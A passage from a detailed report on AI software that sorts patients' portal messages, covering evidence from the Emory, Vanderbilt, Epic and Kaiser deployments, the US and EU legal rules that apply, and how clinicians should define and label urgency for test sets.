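An interaction here means a staff member reading, forwarding or replying to a message. Staff first opened the routed conversations about an hour sooner and finished them 22.5 hours sooner, so nearly all of the time saved came after the first opening. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but two fewer interactions saved roughly 21 hours, or more than ten hours each. That is plausible if every forwarded message joins the back of another person's queue and sometimes waits there overnight. A centre whose messages rarely change hands therefore has much less to gain from routing.

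#### Weaknesses in the design

The physicians who took part had volunteered, and they may have had better-organised teams than their colleagues. The researchers did not assign conversations to the two groups at random. If the routed group contained more refill requests, it would have finished sooner whatever the software did. Staff also knew about the study, and two weeks is short enough for people to keep up extra effort. These problems do not easily explain a difference of 22 hours, but a centre should not expect a difference that large.

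None of the main measures concerned safety. A conversation counted as complete when staff had finished with it, whether or not the patient got the right answer, so a clerk who closed a message too early would improve the average.

Harzand and colleagues report that the model's recall (sensitivity) was above 95% in all five classes. For urgent messages, this figure is probably based on a small number of cases. If 3% of the routed conversations were urgent, there were about 14, and the model must have caught all of them, because a single miss would have lowered sensitivity to 93%. But a model that misses almost one urgent message in five would still have a 5% chance of catching 14 in a row.

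The system also had a fallback for messages that the model could not label with enough confidence, but none of the 469 messages triggered it. The study therefore provides no evidence that the fallback works. The confidence threshold may also have been low, since patients' messages are often ambiguous and a stricter threshold would normally have sent at least a few to a person.

#### The company behind the model

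Switchboard, MD, an Atlanta company, funded the study and sells the model's successor as MDAware. All five preprint authors had ties to the company. One was an employee, two were consultants and two had received in-kind research support. The employee was Blake Anderson, first author of the final version, who also practises at Emory. *NEJM AI Study Reveals 84% Faster Resolution of Patient Messages* (Switchboard, MD, 2025) identifies him as the company's founder, chief executive and chief technology officer. A group with no stake in the product should repeat the study before other centres rely on it, although company funding does not make the results wrong.

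The company's 2025 release claims a 40% cut in "EHR inbox burden", but the study found 40% fewer staff interactions per conversation. That is not the same as a cut in burden, because the same number of conversations still arrived and the study did not measure how long staff spent on them. Switchboard, MD's *Emory Healthcare Sees 30% Reduction in Clinician Inboxes* (2024) reports that the company's software was rerouting 30% of portal messages at four Emory specialty clinics to dedicated staff. That figure does not show whether the messages went to the right people. Neither result is evidence about Epic's product, whose categories Emory used in a later routing pilot.

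In December 2025, Switchboard, MD (2025) claimed that an unnamed health system in the Midwest had cut "provider message touches" by 42%. The announcement gives no baseline, number of messages or method. Provider touches can fall because nurses and clerks handle the messages instead, while total staff time stays the same or rises. The company also claims that the software instantly routed 53% of messages to the correct team, but does not explain what happened to the other 47%. It claims that responses to urgent messages became 37 times faster, which is impossible to judge without the actual response times. A centre considering the product should ask for the number of touches by every staff group before and after, and for the number of urgent messages that went to the wrong team.

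### Assistants that act before the patient sends anything

The sorters described so far work on messages that patients have already sent. Medical centres are now adding assistants that respond while the patient is still typing. Some help the patient write a better message. Others may answer the question or book a visit, so that no message reaches the sorter.

#### Vanderbilt's message assistant

Vanderbilt's assistant changes the least. Vanderbilt Health introduced it at one primary care clinic on 1 April 2026 and planned to add other clinics in stages. Patients who select "medical question" can choose to use it. It asks a few follow-up questions and drafts a fuller message, which they can edit. They can also stop answering at any point and send their original wording.

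The assistant runs on a large language model from OpenAI and does not give medical advice. With each patient's question, the software sends the model Vanderbilt's triage protocols and routing instructions, along with national guidelines for nurses, so that the model can generate the questions a Vanderbilt nurse would ask.

The idea came from a 2024 study, summarised in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI could help patients ask better questions of their care teams* (2024). Reviewers rated follow-up questions without knowing who or what had written them. Questions from CLAIR, a model the researchers had trained, were about as clear and concise as those the care team had asked, and more useful. GPT-4's questions were more complete but less clear. The live assistant uses an OpenAI model instead of CLAIR, so the study's best results do not automatically apply to it, though a newer model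 supplied with protocols may well do better than GPT-4 did. Vanderbilt is tracking how patients use the assistant and whether they get answers sooner, but has not yet reported results.

Every message that a patient sends still reaches the care team, but enquiries can be lost when patients abandon the questions partway through. A centre should count these cases. It should also find out what the assistant does when an answer suggests an emergency, which Vanderbilt's announcement does not explain. Asking someone with chest pain three more questions is harmful if the software then only drafts a message for the queue.

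A sorter may also behave differently on these messages, because the assistant's drafts are longer and more orderly than what patients write. The drafts may be easier to classify, but a centre would have to test that. Printing short prompts above the text box is simpler and avoids this problem. *Physicians’ Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* suggests using such prompts to tell patients what to include, for example when they ask about a prescription or a test result.

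#### Epic's Ask Emmie

Ask Emmie is a chatbot in Epic's patient portal that can answer patients' questions directly. It draws on the patient's chart and also discusses symptoms and general health. Epic says it can ask follow-up questions. Sutter Health in California launched it in March 2026, and Reid Health (2026), which serves Indiana and Ohio, followed in May after testing it with employees. Reid's patients must turn it on in their settings, and it works only in English.

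Accounts differ on what the chatbot can do beyond answering questions. In TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026), Trevor Berceau, a research and development director at Epic, gives the example of the chatbot adding a father to the queue for a video visit after he asks about his son's pink eye. According to *Emmie*, Sutter Health's FAQ page for patients, Sutter's version cannot schedule appointments or send messages to the care team. The difference may be due to how each centre sets up the chatbot, so a committee should judge its own configuration rather than the supplier's demonstration.

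According to both accounts, clinicians cannot see the conversations. Sutter also keeps them out of the legal medical record. Berceau told TechTarget that Epic has not settled how to involve clinicians without betraying patients' confidence. TechTarget cites a survey in which a quarter of patients preferred to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms. Some of them might not ask at all if their doctor could read the exchange.

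The same privacy makes errors hard to find. Suppose a patient describes pressure in his chest at 11 p.m., gets a reassuring answer and goes to bed. He sends no message to the centre, so the sorter has nothing to flag and the case does not affect the centre's sensitivity figures. His doctor may never learn that he asked. TechTarget also cites early data in which 42% of people who used an AI chatbot for health did not follow up with a doctor. Many presumably had no need to, but nobody can tell which ones without reading the conversations or checking what happened to the patients.

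Berceau told Newsweek for *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided* that Epic runs thousands of variations of automated tests on the chatbot and checks its output daily. Such tests can catch a change in the chatbot's answers, but they can't show whether a real patient went to hospital when he should have. Suchi Saria, who studies computer science and health policy at Johns Hopkins University, told Newsweek that patient-facing tools should meet the same standard as any other clinical tool but often don't.

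The argument for these chatbots is that patients with a question at night may have nowhere better to take it. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, considers them a net benefit because they are available after urgent care closes and before the clinic opens, although he also asks how hospitals will monitor them. Ask Emmie may be an improvement for the many patients who already use general chatbots that have no access to their charts, but patients who would otherwise have written to a nurse no longer have a trained person reading their message.

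Evidence of savings is limited so far. Fierce Healthcare links the 73% fall in billing messages at Community Health Network to Ask Emmie, which the network switched on in July 2026, only a month before the article appeared. The article also credits the chatbot with saving Ochsner Health's call centre more than 1,000 hours over ten months. A thousand hours over that period is less than one full-time job. At least part of the saving must also come from an earlier version of Emmie, which helped patients with appointments and bills, because Ask Emmie had existed for only about five months by then.

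#### Kaiser Permanente's Intelligent Navigator

The booking assistant in Southern California, the Kaiser Permanente Intelligent Navigator, looks for high-risk symptoms in what patients type and offers suitable options, such as a video visit, a telephone visit or a message to a physician. If a patient mentions chest pain, it connects them to a nurse, who can send them to an emergency department. The medical group developed it from an earlier system that checked for dangerous symptoms when patients booked their own appointments but was difficult to scale, according to *Intuitive AI portal “drives” patients where they need to go* (Lubell, 2026).

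Connecting the patient to a nurse is a better response to an emergency than flagging a message, because the patient is still at the screen. How often the navigator recognises an emergency is less certain. Lubell reports that in a study of 3 million encounters it identified high-risk symptoms with 96% accuracy, 97.5% precision and 96% recall, but elsewhere in the same article gives the accuracy as above 97%. The article also wrongly explains the software's "transformers", a kind of language model, as electrical equipment. A committee should take the figures from the study itself, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

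Another reason to check is that the 96% recall may not be the sensitivity for high-risk symptoms. Researchers often calculate recall for each label and then average the results, weighting each label by how common it is. This weighted average always equals overall accuracy, and Lubell's recall and accuracy figures are the same for both high-risk symptoms (96%) and choosing the right type of care (81.9%).

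Such an average can hide poor performance on high-risk requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are high-risk, and the software catches 10 of them and raises 30 false alarms.

| Measure | High-risk requests | Other requests | Weighted average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 10 of 20 (50%) | 950 of 980 (96.9%) | 96.0% |
| Precision | 10 of 40 (25%) | 950 of 960 (99.0%) | 97.5% |

Accuracy is also 96%, since the software got 960 of the 1,000 requests right. All three figures match the reported ones, yet this software misses half of the emergencies. The navigator may perform far better. To find out, a committee needs to know how many requests in the test were truly high-risk and how many of those the navigator missed.

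Patients seem to find the navigator easier to use. *Why Kaiser Permanente is adding AI to its patient portal*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 3% left without finishing, compared with 30% before. However, a session counts as finished once the patient picks any option, and only about 54% of patients managed to book. Lubell reports that the researchers want future studies to establish baseline measures before introducing such a tool, which is a reason for caution about the comparison.

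#### Enquiries that may reach no clinician

| Assistant | What staff receive | What they may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt's message assistant | The patient's own message or an edited draft | Messages that patients abandon during the questions |
| Ask Emmie | Nothing, unless the patient also writes, calls or books a visit | Any question the patient considers answered, including questions about symptoms |
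| Intelligent Navigator | A booking, a message or, if it detects an emergency, a patient to speak to | Symptoms described in sessions that patients abandon |

The navigator can also delay care for patients who do eventually reach a clinician. If it misses a dangerous symptom and the patient books a routine visit, a clinician may not hear about the symptom for days. A portal message about it might have reached a nurse the next morning.

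Message volume may therefore fall after a centre introduces one of these assistants because patients received good answers, or because they gave up, telephoned or went to an emergency department. Before launch, a centre should decide who can read the conversations for safety reviews and how patients will learn of this. Clinicians could then read a random sample of conversations that mentioned symptoms but led to no message, call or visit within two days, and check what happened to those patients. If neither the centre nor the supplier will allow such a review, it is safer to limit the assistant to billing, directions and other questions that no clinician would need to see.

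## Which laws and standards apply to a message sorter

Neither the US Congress nor the European Union has written a law specifically about sorting patients' messages, so a medical centre has to work out how general rules on devices, discrimination, privacy and AI apply. The answer depends on what the sorter does. Three invented examples illustrate how sorters can differ. A refill sorter labels requests for repeat prescriptions, and a nurse or pharmacist still reads each one. An emergency sorter flags messages that may describe an emergency and moves them to the top of a nurse's queue. A clerk sorter sends messages it classifies as administrative to clerks, who can close them without a clinician seeing them.

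### When the FDA treats a sorter as a medical device

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and reviews many of them before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. One is software for administrative support in a health care facility, which FDA slides list alongside electronic patient records. Another is decision support that helps clinicians without replacing their judgement.

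The refill sorter probably counts as administrative support, as long as it does not change the prescription. If it also advised the pharmacist to approve the refill or change the dose, it would be recommending treatment.

The emergency sorter deals with symptoms, so its maker would need the exemption for decision support, which requires the software to meet four conditions. The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January.

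| Condition for exemption | How a sorter could fail it |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | It analyses photographs that patients attach |
| It works from medical information, such as symptoms or test results | It relies on information with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| It supports a health care professional's decision without directing it | A clerk acts on the output, or the output is a specific diagnosis or instruction |
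| The professional can review the basis for the output and does not rely primarily on it | The decision is too urgent to leave time for a review |

A sorter can easily lose the exemption by accident if it handles photographs, because the FDA counts an ordinary picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A sorter that reads a patient's description of a rash could therefore be exempt, but it could not be if it also examined her phone photo. Analysing repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor could also lose the exemption, because the FDA treats them as a pattern, whereas it treats a single blood glucose result as medical information.

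#### Flags for emergencies

None of the guidance's examples involves a portal message. The closest, which the FDA classes as a device, is software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a clinician. A product marketed for detecting strokes from patients' messages closely fits that description.

The sorter's supplier could reply that the basis for the flag is the patient's own message. The nurse reads it in a minute or two and makes up her own mind, so she doesn't rely on the flag to diagnose anything. This argument is reasonable for flagged messages but weak for the rest, because the nurse hasn't reviewed the unflagged messages while she works through the flagged ones. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on software, which it says includes failing to act because no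 prompt appeared.

FDA officials discussed a closely related question at a public briefing in March 2026. According to the transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026), Aneesh Deoras of the agency's digital health centre said the law does not explicitly exempt software that generates alerts or prioritises patient information. An alert can still qualify for exemption if it meets all four conditions, and he advised makers to consider whether the clinician has time to examine the basis for the alert.

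The definition of "urgent" therefore matters legally as well as clinically. The FDA regards a prediction of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as too time-critical for the exemption, although Deoras added that some warnings about harm within 24 hours might still qualify. The Southern California cancer model, which looks for symptoms that need review within 24 to 48 hours, would have a better case for exemption than a sorter looking for chest pain. A supplier that tells customers its product saves stroke patients would find it hard to convince the FDA that the product is not time-critical.

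The 2026 guidance is more lenient towards software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. Such software can fail the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy could apply to a sorter that marks messages for review within a few days. It does not apply to the emergency sorter, because a time-critical use also fails the fourth condition.

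Deoras also said software built on a large language model can meet the fourth condition if it lets the clinician review the basis for its output. A bare "urgent" label gives the nurse little to review. Highlighting the sentence that prompted the label would help, although the developer would have to check that the highlighted sentence did lead to the label. The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, including the patients whose data they used, and a warning when expected information is missing.

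#### Output for clerks and patients

A maker cannot use the clinicians' exemption for clinical recommendations that only scheduling clerks receive, because the FDA does not count these clerks as health care professionals. The FDA's definition covers people whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified. Many medical assistants may not qualify either, since their certificates often come from private organisations.

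The maker would have to argue that the sorter is administrative, which is easy to accept for a message containing only "please move my Tuesday appointment". But classifying a message as administrative also implies that it contains no symptom a clinician should see. The FDA has not said whether that implied judgement makes a sorter a device. The case for regulating the sorter is stronger if the clerk can close the message, because a clinician may never check the judgement.

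Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device under the guidance, although under other policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products. The guidance's rule applies more clearly to symptom chatbots than to sorters, whose output normally stays with staff. But a sorter that automatically told a patient his symptoms could wait until Monday would count as a device.

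#### Getting an answer

A supplier that is unsure whether its product is a device can ask the FDA for a determination through a 513(g) request, or submit questions about how the conditions apply. A buyer should ask whether the supplier did so and read the reply. Without one, a supplier's statement that its product is "non-device" is only its own opinion, and the FDA can disagree. The guidance is a non-binding interpretation of binding law.

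Some sorters, like those at Duke and in Southern California, were built in-house. Federal rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice. It is also unclear whether a medical centre with hundreds of clinics can use that exemption for software its own staff wrote.

The FDA may add rules for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on them and asked for comments (FDA, 2026), but it has set no new requirements. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A refill sorter would score low on both. An emergency sorter acts with little independence, but its errors are serious, and a clerk sorter could score high on both.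 The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device, which would leave open the dispute over whether sorters meet it.

### What record suppliers no longer have to disclose

Until now, a hospital could learn a good deal about a supplier's model through a separate federal programme, in which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Hospitals have a strong reason to buy certified systems, because providers need them to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*).

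ONC's criterion on decision support required suppliers of certified record systems to disclose details of the predictive tools they included, in what people called a "model card". Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the required details as the intended use, the target patients and users, known risks, the training data and inputs, and the process for external validation. The requirement did not cover sorters that medical centres built for themselves, but it probably covered a record supplier's own sorter, because the criterion's definition of a predictive tool included software that learns from training data and produces a classification.

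ONC has now abolished the requirement in its HTI-5 final rule, which appeared in October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC abandoned most of its proposed removals of criteria but went ahead with this one. The rule ends both the disclosures and suppliers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was.

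A medical centre can still get the information by writing the same items into its contract. It should do this before signing, because a supplier has less reason to hand over test results once the sorter is live. The old criterion made suppliers describe their testing but set no minimum sensitivity, so a sorter with a complete model card could still miss many emergencies. A contract can go further and require the supplier to give notice before changing the underlying model.

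### Discrimination and privacy

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The law applies to hospitals, other providers and insurers, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes. A medical centre therefore cannot leave compliance to its supplier.

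The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) sets out the 2024 rules under this law, including § 92.210 on "patient care decision support tools". A centre must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any protected characteristic, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. These duties have applied since 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025).

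The emergency sorter supports clinical decisions, so the rules almost certainly cover it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which wrote the rules, meant to exclude purely administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools. The refill sorter is a borderline case. The clerk sorter looks administrative, but it determines which patients a clinician hears from, so a cautious centre would treat it as covered. The general ban on discrimination still applies to tools classed as administrative.

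What counts as an input is less clear. A sorter that takes the patient's age from the record clearly uses a protected characteristic. One that reads only the message has no field for race or disability, but patients mention pregnancies and wheelchairs, and some write in Spanish. The department has not said whether such words "measure" a characteristic. Centres can test whether the sorter works worse for some groups without waiting for an answer. HTI-5 makes it harder to identify these inputs, because it abolishes the disclosures that showed hospitals which of these characteristics a supplier's model used.

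The department has said it will judge "reasonable efforts" partly by a centre's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told the centre, and whether the centre has a process for evaluating tools. A large medical centre would struggle to argue that it lacked the resources for testing. The same rules also require a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical text. A centre that uses machine translation so that clerks can handle messages should take legal advice on whether that requirement applies.

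#### HIPAA and outside models

HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of medical records, allows a centre to send portal messages to an outside model if it first has a contract with the supplier. The supplier that receives the messages becomes a "business associate" and may use them only as the contract and the law allow. If the record supplier passes messages to a cloud company that runs the model, those two companies also need a contract. Messages that staff paste into a public chatbot have no such protection.

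The contract should specify whether anyone may use patients' messages to improve the model. Training a product for other customers goes beyond sorting this centre's inbox, and a centre that objects should expressly prohibit it rather than rely on general wording about "service improvement". Free text is difficult to make anonymous, even with names removed, because patients also mention relatives, employers and places.

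HIPAA also requires a security risk analysis and in many cases limits disclosures to the minimum information necessary. A refill sorter may need the message and the medication list, but is unlikely to need the whole chart. Clinicians may generally read messages to test a sorter as part of quality improvement. If the main aim is to produce general knowledge for publication, research rules apply and the centre needs patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

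None of these duties concerns accuracy. A sorter could comply with HIPAA perfectly and miss half of the emergencies.

### California and Texas

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages that generative AI writes to patients about their clinical information. A health facility, clinic or physicians' practice must add a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The law does not cover sorting, so a centre can use all three example sorters without the notice if people write the replies.

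The law starts to apply when the system also answers messages. If a sorter sends a question to a drafting tool and a clinical reply goes out automatically, the centre needs the notice. It does not need the notice if a licensed or certified human provider reads and reviews the draft first, but a clerk's approval would not be enough. The law does not cover replies about scheduling or billing.

Texas has two disclosure laws, and both are harder to interpret. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review the resulting records, and requires them to tell patients that they use it. The refill sorter has no diagnostic purpose, but the emergency sorter might if a court decided that recognising a possible stroke is part of diagnosis. The law also requires electronic health records to stay in the United States, so a Texas centre should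 ask where the outside model stores the messages it processes.

Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used "in relation to health care service or treatment". That wording alone is broad enough to include sorting. But elsewhere the law describes the disclosure as telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, and patients do not interact with a sorter. The state has not settled which reading is right. A short notice in the portal would cost little and would probably satisfy both laws.

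For the clerk sorter, older state laws on who may practise medicine and nursing matter more than any of these. The Medical Board of California, for example, tells medical assistants that they may not triage patients by telephone on their own, because the law does not authorise them to interpret symptoms. Triaging a written message presumably requires the same judgement. A clerk may book the appointment a patient asked for but should not decide that the new chest pain she mentioned can wait until then, and using software does not change what state law allows the clerk to do.

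### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list includes AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending emergency services, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

Portals are not emergency services, and most tell patients not to use them as such. One could therefore argue that the phrase covers software in emergency departments and ambulance control rooms, but not the emergency sorter. The opposing argument is that the sorter exists to find emergencies and decide which patients staff attend to first, which is an ordinary meaning of triage. The Act does not resolve the question, but a supplier that advertises "AI triage for urgent messages" would find it harder to argue that the phrase does not apply.

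The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Its introduction gives the example of sorting incoming documents into categories, which describes the refill sorter well. The emergency sorter may not qualify, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling in EU law includes automated evaluation of a person's health. A sorter that estimates from a message how ill its sender is comes close to that definition.

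#### Medical device rules

Sorters can also become high-risk through the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Devices in these classes need approval from an independent body, and AI that needs such approval is high-risk under the AI Act. An emergency sorter sold in Europe would probably be a device, because its maker intends it to influence how quickly a clinician assesses a particular patient. The refill sorter probably would not be, and the clerk sorter's status is as uncertain as it is in the United States.

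The Medical Device Regulation exempts hospitals from some requirements for devices that they make and use themselves, but they must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet their needs. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the software classes and to how the AI Act applies to devices. A centre that plans to buy a sorter should check the proposal's status.

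#### Human oversight and the new dates

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

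Nothing prompts anyone to correct a missed flag. To meet the purpose of Article 14, a centre would therefore have to give somebody time to read at least a sample of the unflagged messages, and the power to switch the ranking off.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Uses listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. An emergency sorter that counts as a triage system must therefore comply eight months earlier than one that is high-risk only because it is a device. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, regardless of these dates.

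### Voluntary standards

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommend that each organisation set up AI governance, tell patients how it uses AI, protect their data, assess bias, train staff, monitor tools after launch and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it.

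The guidance is useful mostly as a plan for the committee's work. It sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum wait, so a centre could follow every recommendation and still approve a sorter that misses too many emergencies. The guidance may gain legal weight indirectly, because a patient's lawyer could ask why a centre ignored recommendations from its own accreditor.

American Medical Association policy holds that when an organisation requires physicians to use an AI system and so prevents them from reducing the risk themselves, the organisation should bear the liability. The association also wants developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for their systems' failures. Courts do not have to follow this policy, but it fits the clerk sorter well, since a physician cannot correct a sorting error if she never receives the message.

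### Who answers for a delayed or misrouted message

An American patient harmed by a delay in reading a message would normally sue for negligence under state law. The patient would have to show that the centre owed a duty of care, that its handling of the message fell below a reasonable standard, and that the delay caused the harm. Causation is often the hardest to prove. If a patient wrote six hours after a stroke began, reading the message sooner might not have changed the outcome.

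The medical centre is the most likely defendant. It is liable for mistakes its employees make at work, such as a clerk closing a message about chest pain, and in many states for running an unsafe system. Buying software does not pass this responsibility to the supplier. Warning patients not to use the portal for emergencies helps the centre's defence, but installing a sorter to detect emergencies weakens that defence because it shows that the centre expected such messages.

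The individual physician's legal position depends more on the facts of the case. A physician who left a flagged message unread for a day has little excuse. If the sorter sent the message to a clerk and the physician never saw it, she has a much better defence, unless the centre's policy still makes her responsible for everything her patients send. The centre should therefore set out in writing, before launch, who is responsible for a message at each stage.

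Patients or centres can also sue the supplier, but American courts have disagreed over whether software is a product under product liability law, and suppliers often use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Under it, an injured patient will be able to claim against the maker of a defective sorter without proving that the maker was careless.

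No published US appeal decision appears to deal with a message that an AI sorter delayed. When such a case comes, the sorter's logs will probably be central evidence, since they can show the message's score, the threshold, where the message went and when somebody opened it. A centre that never recorded why it chose that threshold will have trouble showing that the choice was reasonable.

### Binding rules and open questions in December 2026

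| Rule | Whom it binds | Evidence it requires | What remains unanswered for sorters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Makers of sorters that count as devices | Usually test data for FDA review; for exempt decision support, enough information for clinicians to review the output | Whether an emergency flag on a portal message is a device; whether judging a message "administrative" is a clinical function; how far home-built sorters are exempt |
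| ONC decision support criterion | Suppliers of certified records, but no disclosure or risk management duties for predictive tools from 28 December 2026 | None on these points after that date | Whether suppliers will keep disclosing voluntarily |
| Section 1557, § 92.210 | Medical centres and insurers that receive federal money | Reasonable efforts to identify covered tools and reduce the risk of discrimination; no set test | Whether words in a message count as inputs that measure race, disability or other protected characteristics |
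| HIPAA | Medical centres and suppliers that handle their messages | Contracts with suppliers and a security risk analysis | How much of the chart a sorter may receive |
| California AB 3030 | Health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices | A notice on AI-written clinical messages, or review by a licensed or certified provider | Little, because the law does not cover sorting |
| Texas SB 1188 and HB 149 | Practitioners and providers in Texas | Disclosure to patients; review of AI-generated records for diagnostic uses | Whether sorting is diagnostic, or requires disclosure at all |
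| State licensing and negligence law | Medical centres, clinicians and other staff | Proof that staff acted within their authority and that the centre took reasonable care | How courts will judge a delay that a sorter caused |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Makers and users, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, technical documents, logs and trained human overseers | Whether flagging portal messages is "emergency healthcare patient triage" |
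| EU Medical Device Regulation | Makers of sorters that count as devices, with lighter rules for some hospital-made devices | Clinical evaluation and, from class IIa upwards, independent approval | Whether a clerk sorter is a device |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance; American Medical Association policy | Nobody | None by law | Whether courts will use them as a measure of reasonable care |

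## Deciding what counts as urgent and labelling test messages

Every accuracy figure for a sorter measures how often the sorter agrees with reference labels that clinicians gave to a set of test messages. Errors in those labels make the figure wrong, and a better model can't fix that. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are truly urgent. The clinicians label all 20 as urgent, but they also mislabel 1% of the other messages as urgent, which adds about 10. A perfect sorter would flag only the 20 truly urgent messages, so its measured sensitivity would be about 67%, or 20 out of about 30.

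### Writing the definition

Each centre has to write its own definition of urgent. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* reports that there is no known accepted scale for medical urgency outside emergency medicine. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support* (2023), which describes a message sorter at UCLA, notes that there is no standard for acceptable response times either.

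A usable definition of "urgent" specifies an action and a time. Labellers asked to identify "potentially serious" messages each have to guess how serious, whereas a nurse can judge whether a nurse should telephone the patient within an hour of the message arriving. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, two physicians reviewed records of how colleagues had responded to alerts. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the colleague had acted (a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on the reasons for leaving treatment unchanged (0.45). Recognising a past action is easier than deciding what a new message needs, so labellers will not reach 0.96, but questions about actions still seem a better basis for labels than questions about reasoning.

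With clinicians at a regional medical centre, the pairwise ranking team wrote a scale that ties each level to an action.

| Level | What the patient needs |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Emergency care for life-threatening symptoms |
| 2 | Same-day care, such as an urgent care clinic |
| 3 | A visit within one to three days |
| 4 | A visit, with no time pressure |
| 5 | Advice on treating the problem at home |
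| 6 | No medical attention |

A centre that adopts such a scale still has to decide which levels count as urgent. Of the team's 388 real portal messages, 34 were at level 1 and 68 at level 2, so counting level 2 (same-day care) as urgent would triple the number of urgent messages from 34 to 102.

The written guide should also cover difficult cases. Whether a message sounds anxious or calm does not determine how urgent it is. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, by Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues, neurologists labelled messages to an epilepsy clinic by medical urgency alone, ignoring administrative considerations. That rule is sensible, but labellers need to know in advance how to treat what looks like an ordinary refill request from a patient who will run out of seizure tablets tonight.

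### Choosing labellers and settling disagreements

Urgency should be labelled by the people who would act on it, usually triage nurses and physicians from the clinics that will use the sorter. Less experienced staff can label topics. In *Probing Patient Messages Enhanced by Natural Language Processing*, six medical students labelled the content of 2,994 Mayo Clinic messages, using a guide that drew on discussions with physicians, nurses and other staff.

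Labellers first practise on messages that will not be in the test set, and the team rewrites the guide wherever they disagree. At least two of them then label every test message without seeing each other's labels, the sorter's output or what happened to the patient. If they disagree, a third clinician decides, or a panel of three physicians can vote, as in the Medicaid study mentioned earlier. The centre should keep both the original and final labels. One reader may be enough for training messages, as for Emory's routing model, but nobody can tell from a single label how often a second clinician would have disagreed.

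Test messages must also come from different patients than the training messages. Patients write repeatedly about the same illness in the same words, so a model trained on a patient's first five messages has an unfair advantage on the sixth. One Johns Hopkins collection, described below, has 6,941 messages from 497 patients, or about 14 each. If developers put a random fifth of those messages in the test set, a patient with 14 messages would have a 96% chance of appearing in both the training and test sets. A sorter that runs on written instructions needs the same separation, because the messages staff use to improve the instructions are in effect training messages.

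### Measuring agreement between labellers

Suppose two nurses each label 200 messages.

| | Nurse B: urgent | Nurse B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nurse A: urgent | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Nurse A: not urgent | 8 | 170 | 178 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

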